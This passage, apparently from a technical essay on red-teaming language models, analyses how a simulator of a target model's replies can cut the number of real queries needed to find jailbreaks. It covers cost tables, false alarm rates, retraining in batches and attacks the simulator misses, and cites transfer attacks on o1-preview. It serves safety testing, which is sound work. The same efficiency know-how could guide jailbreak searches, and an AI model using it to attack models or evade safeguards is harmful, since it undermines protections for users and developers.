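Simulating replies also takes computation. The planner has to simulate 1,250 candidates for every real attack it finds. The table includes this computation, measured in target replies.

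| Cost per confirmed attack | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries alone | 14 | 126 |
| With simulated replies at 1% of a target reply | 26 | 138 |
| With simulated replies at 10% of a target reply | 139 | 251 |

If the target's replies are scarce, the top row matters most. If computation is the main constraint, simulation with a substitute model a tenth the size of the target may use most of the available computation.

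Random trial is also a weak baseline, because a planner that searches on the target directly learns from every reply. In the pool where 0.8% of randomly chosen messages succeeded, Lee and colleagues' adaptive search needed about 10 queries per success, or 2.6 when it could also edit the messages. If 0.8% of candidates are real attacks, the simulator in the example would need about 2.6 queries per confirmed attack at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 17 at a rate of 10%. The simulator would therefore do no better than the best direct search, even without counting the queries used to train it.

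Those training queries can be the largest cost. If B is the number of training queries, A the number of queries that a direct search needs per success, and C the number that the simulator needs, the simulator saves queries only after it has found more than

B / (A − C)

real attacks. Suppose the team used 10,000 target replies to train the simulator, and a direct search would need 50 queries per success. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the simulator pays for itself after about 270 confirmed attacks, more than three times as many as the 80 in the example. At a rate of 10%, it never does. A developer that already has records of its target's replies can ignore most of this cost.

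A simulator is therefore most attractive when the team already has records, has few queries left, and is looking for weaknesses so rare that a direct search would get almost only refusals. But rare failures are also hard for a simulator to learn, and the direct evidence is mixed. Singh and colleagues' simulated search did better than direct methods on plain requests and worse on instructions planted in retrieved text.

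### Sending more than one candidate

Each confirmed attack takes 14 queries, so a team that replays only the planner's best candidate for each goal will usually fail. If every candidate independently had a 7.4% chance of working, ten candidates would have a 54% chance of including at least one real attack. The gain would be smaller in practice because candidates for the same goal tend to be similar and fail together.

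In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched for attacks on a substitute model, then sent many candidates to targets whose internal probabilities they couldn't read. They succeeded for 56% of goals on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and for all goals on a DeepSeek model. They report that this beat existing transfer methods. These are success rates per goal, so most individual candidates may still have worked only on the substitute.

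### Retraining on a small number of replays

A team with 200 replays left could use them all after one search and expect about 15 real attacks. It could instead replay 100 candidates, retrain the simulator, search again, and replay 100 new candidates. If retraining cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.2%, about 29% of the new simulated successes would be real, and the team would find about 36 attacks in total. If retraining changed nothing, the team would still find about 15. Working in two batches uses the same number of queries but takes more time and computation.

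But 100 new conversations may have little effect on a simulator trained on 50,000. To make them a fifth of the training examples, the team would have to use each new conversation 125 times as often as each old one. The simulator might then memorise them or forget what it had learned about ordinary conversations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues saw such forgetting in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised the simulator's average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while training on comparisons from situations chosen by RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

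Kötz and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new model from scratch on all the data in every round, which is practical for a tiny network but rarely for a language model. A red team can instead mix old conversations into each round of training, then check the simulator on a fixed set of real conversations and known attacks.

The team should also add the attacks that worked to the simulator's training data. ARIsTEO stops at the first real failure, so it retrains only on tests that the system under test passed. Kötz and colleagues' system usually stops there too, but if its calculation hadn't reached a proper solution, it treats the failure as a fluke, adds it to the training data and continues. A red team usually wants many attacks, so it keeps going after the first success. If it added only failed attacks, the simulator could learn that the target refuses everything unusual.

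Even good retraining leaves some spurious attacks because, according to Gao and colleagues' analysis, fresh data don't reduce the damage from selection. The planner may also find errors it hadn't reached before. The team should therefore measure the spurious rate again after each search, and switch to searching on the target if the simulator no longer saves queries.

### Weaknesses the simulator never proposes

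The loop corrects the simulator only on messages the planner selects for testing. If the simulator refuses a message that the real target would answer, the loop never replays that message on the target, so the error stays in the next version. Retraining can make this worse. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.2%, but also reduces the number of real attacks the simulator recognises from 80 to 50 out of 100. The number of queries per confirmed attack falls from 14 to 5, which looks like progress, but the search can now find 30 fewer attacks.

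SimFusion's crude simulators had many such gaps. For one driving system, only 11% of the failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the crude one. For the other system, 25% did. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from crude failures could make it harder to find failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator. They accept this because they want to find a likely and instructive failure, not estimate how often the system fails. This is harder to accept for a red team that wants to know how safe its target is.

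The team could reserve some of its tests on the real target, perhaps a fifth, for candidates that the simulator didn't choose. These could come from a direct search on the target, attacks that worked on other models, or a sample of the candidates that the simulator rejected. The team should add any that work to the simulator's training data, since they correct errors that testing only the simulator's choices can't reveal.
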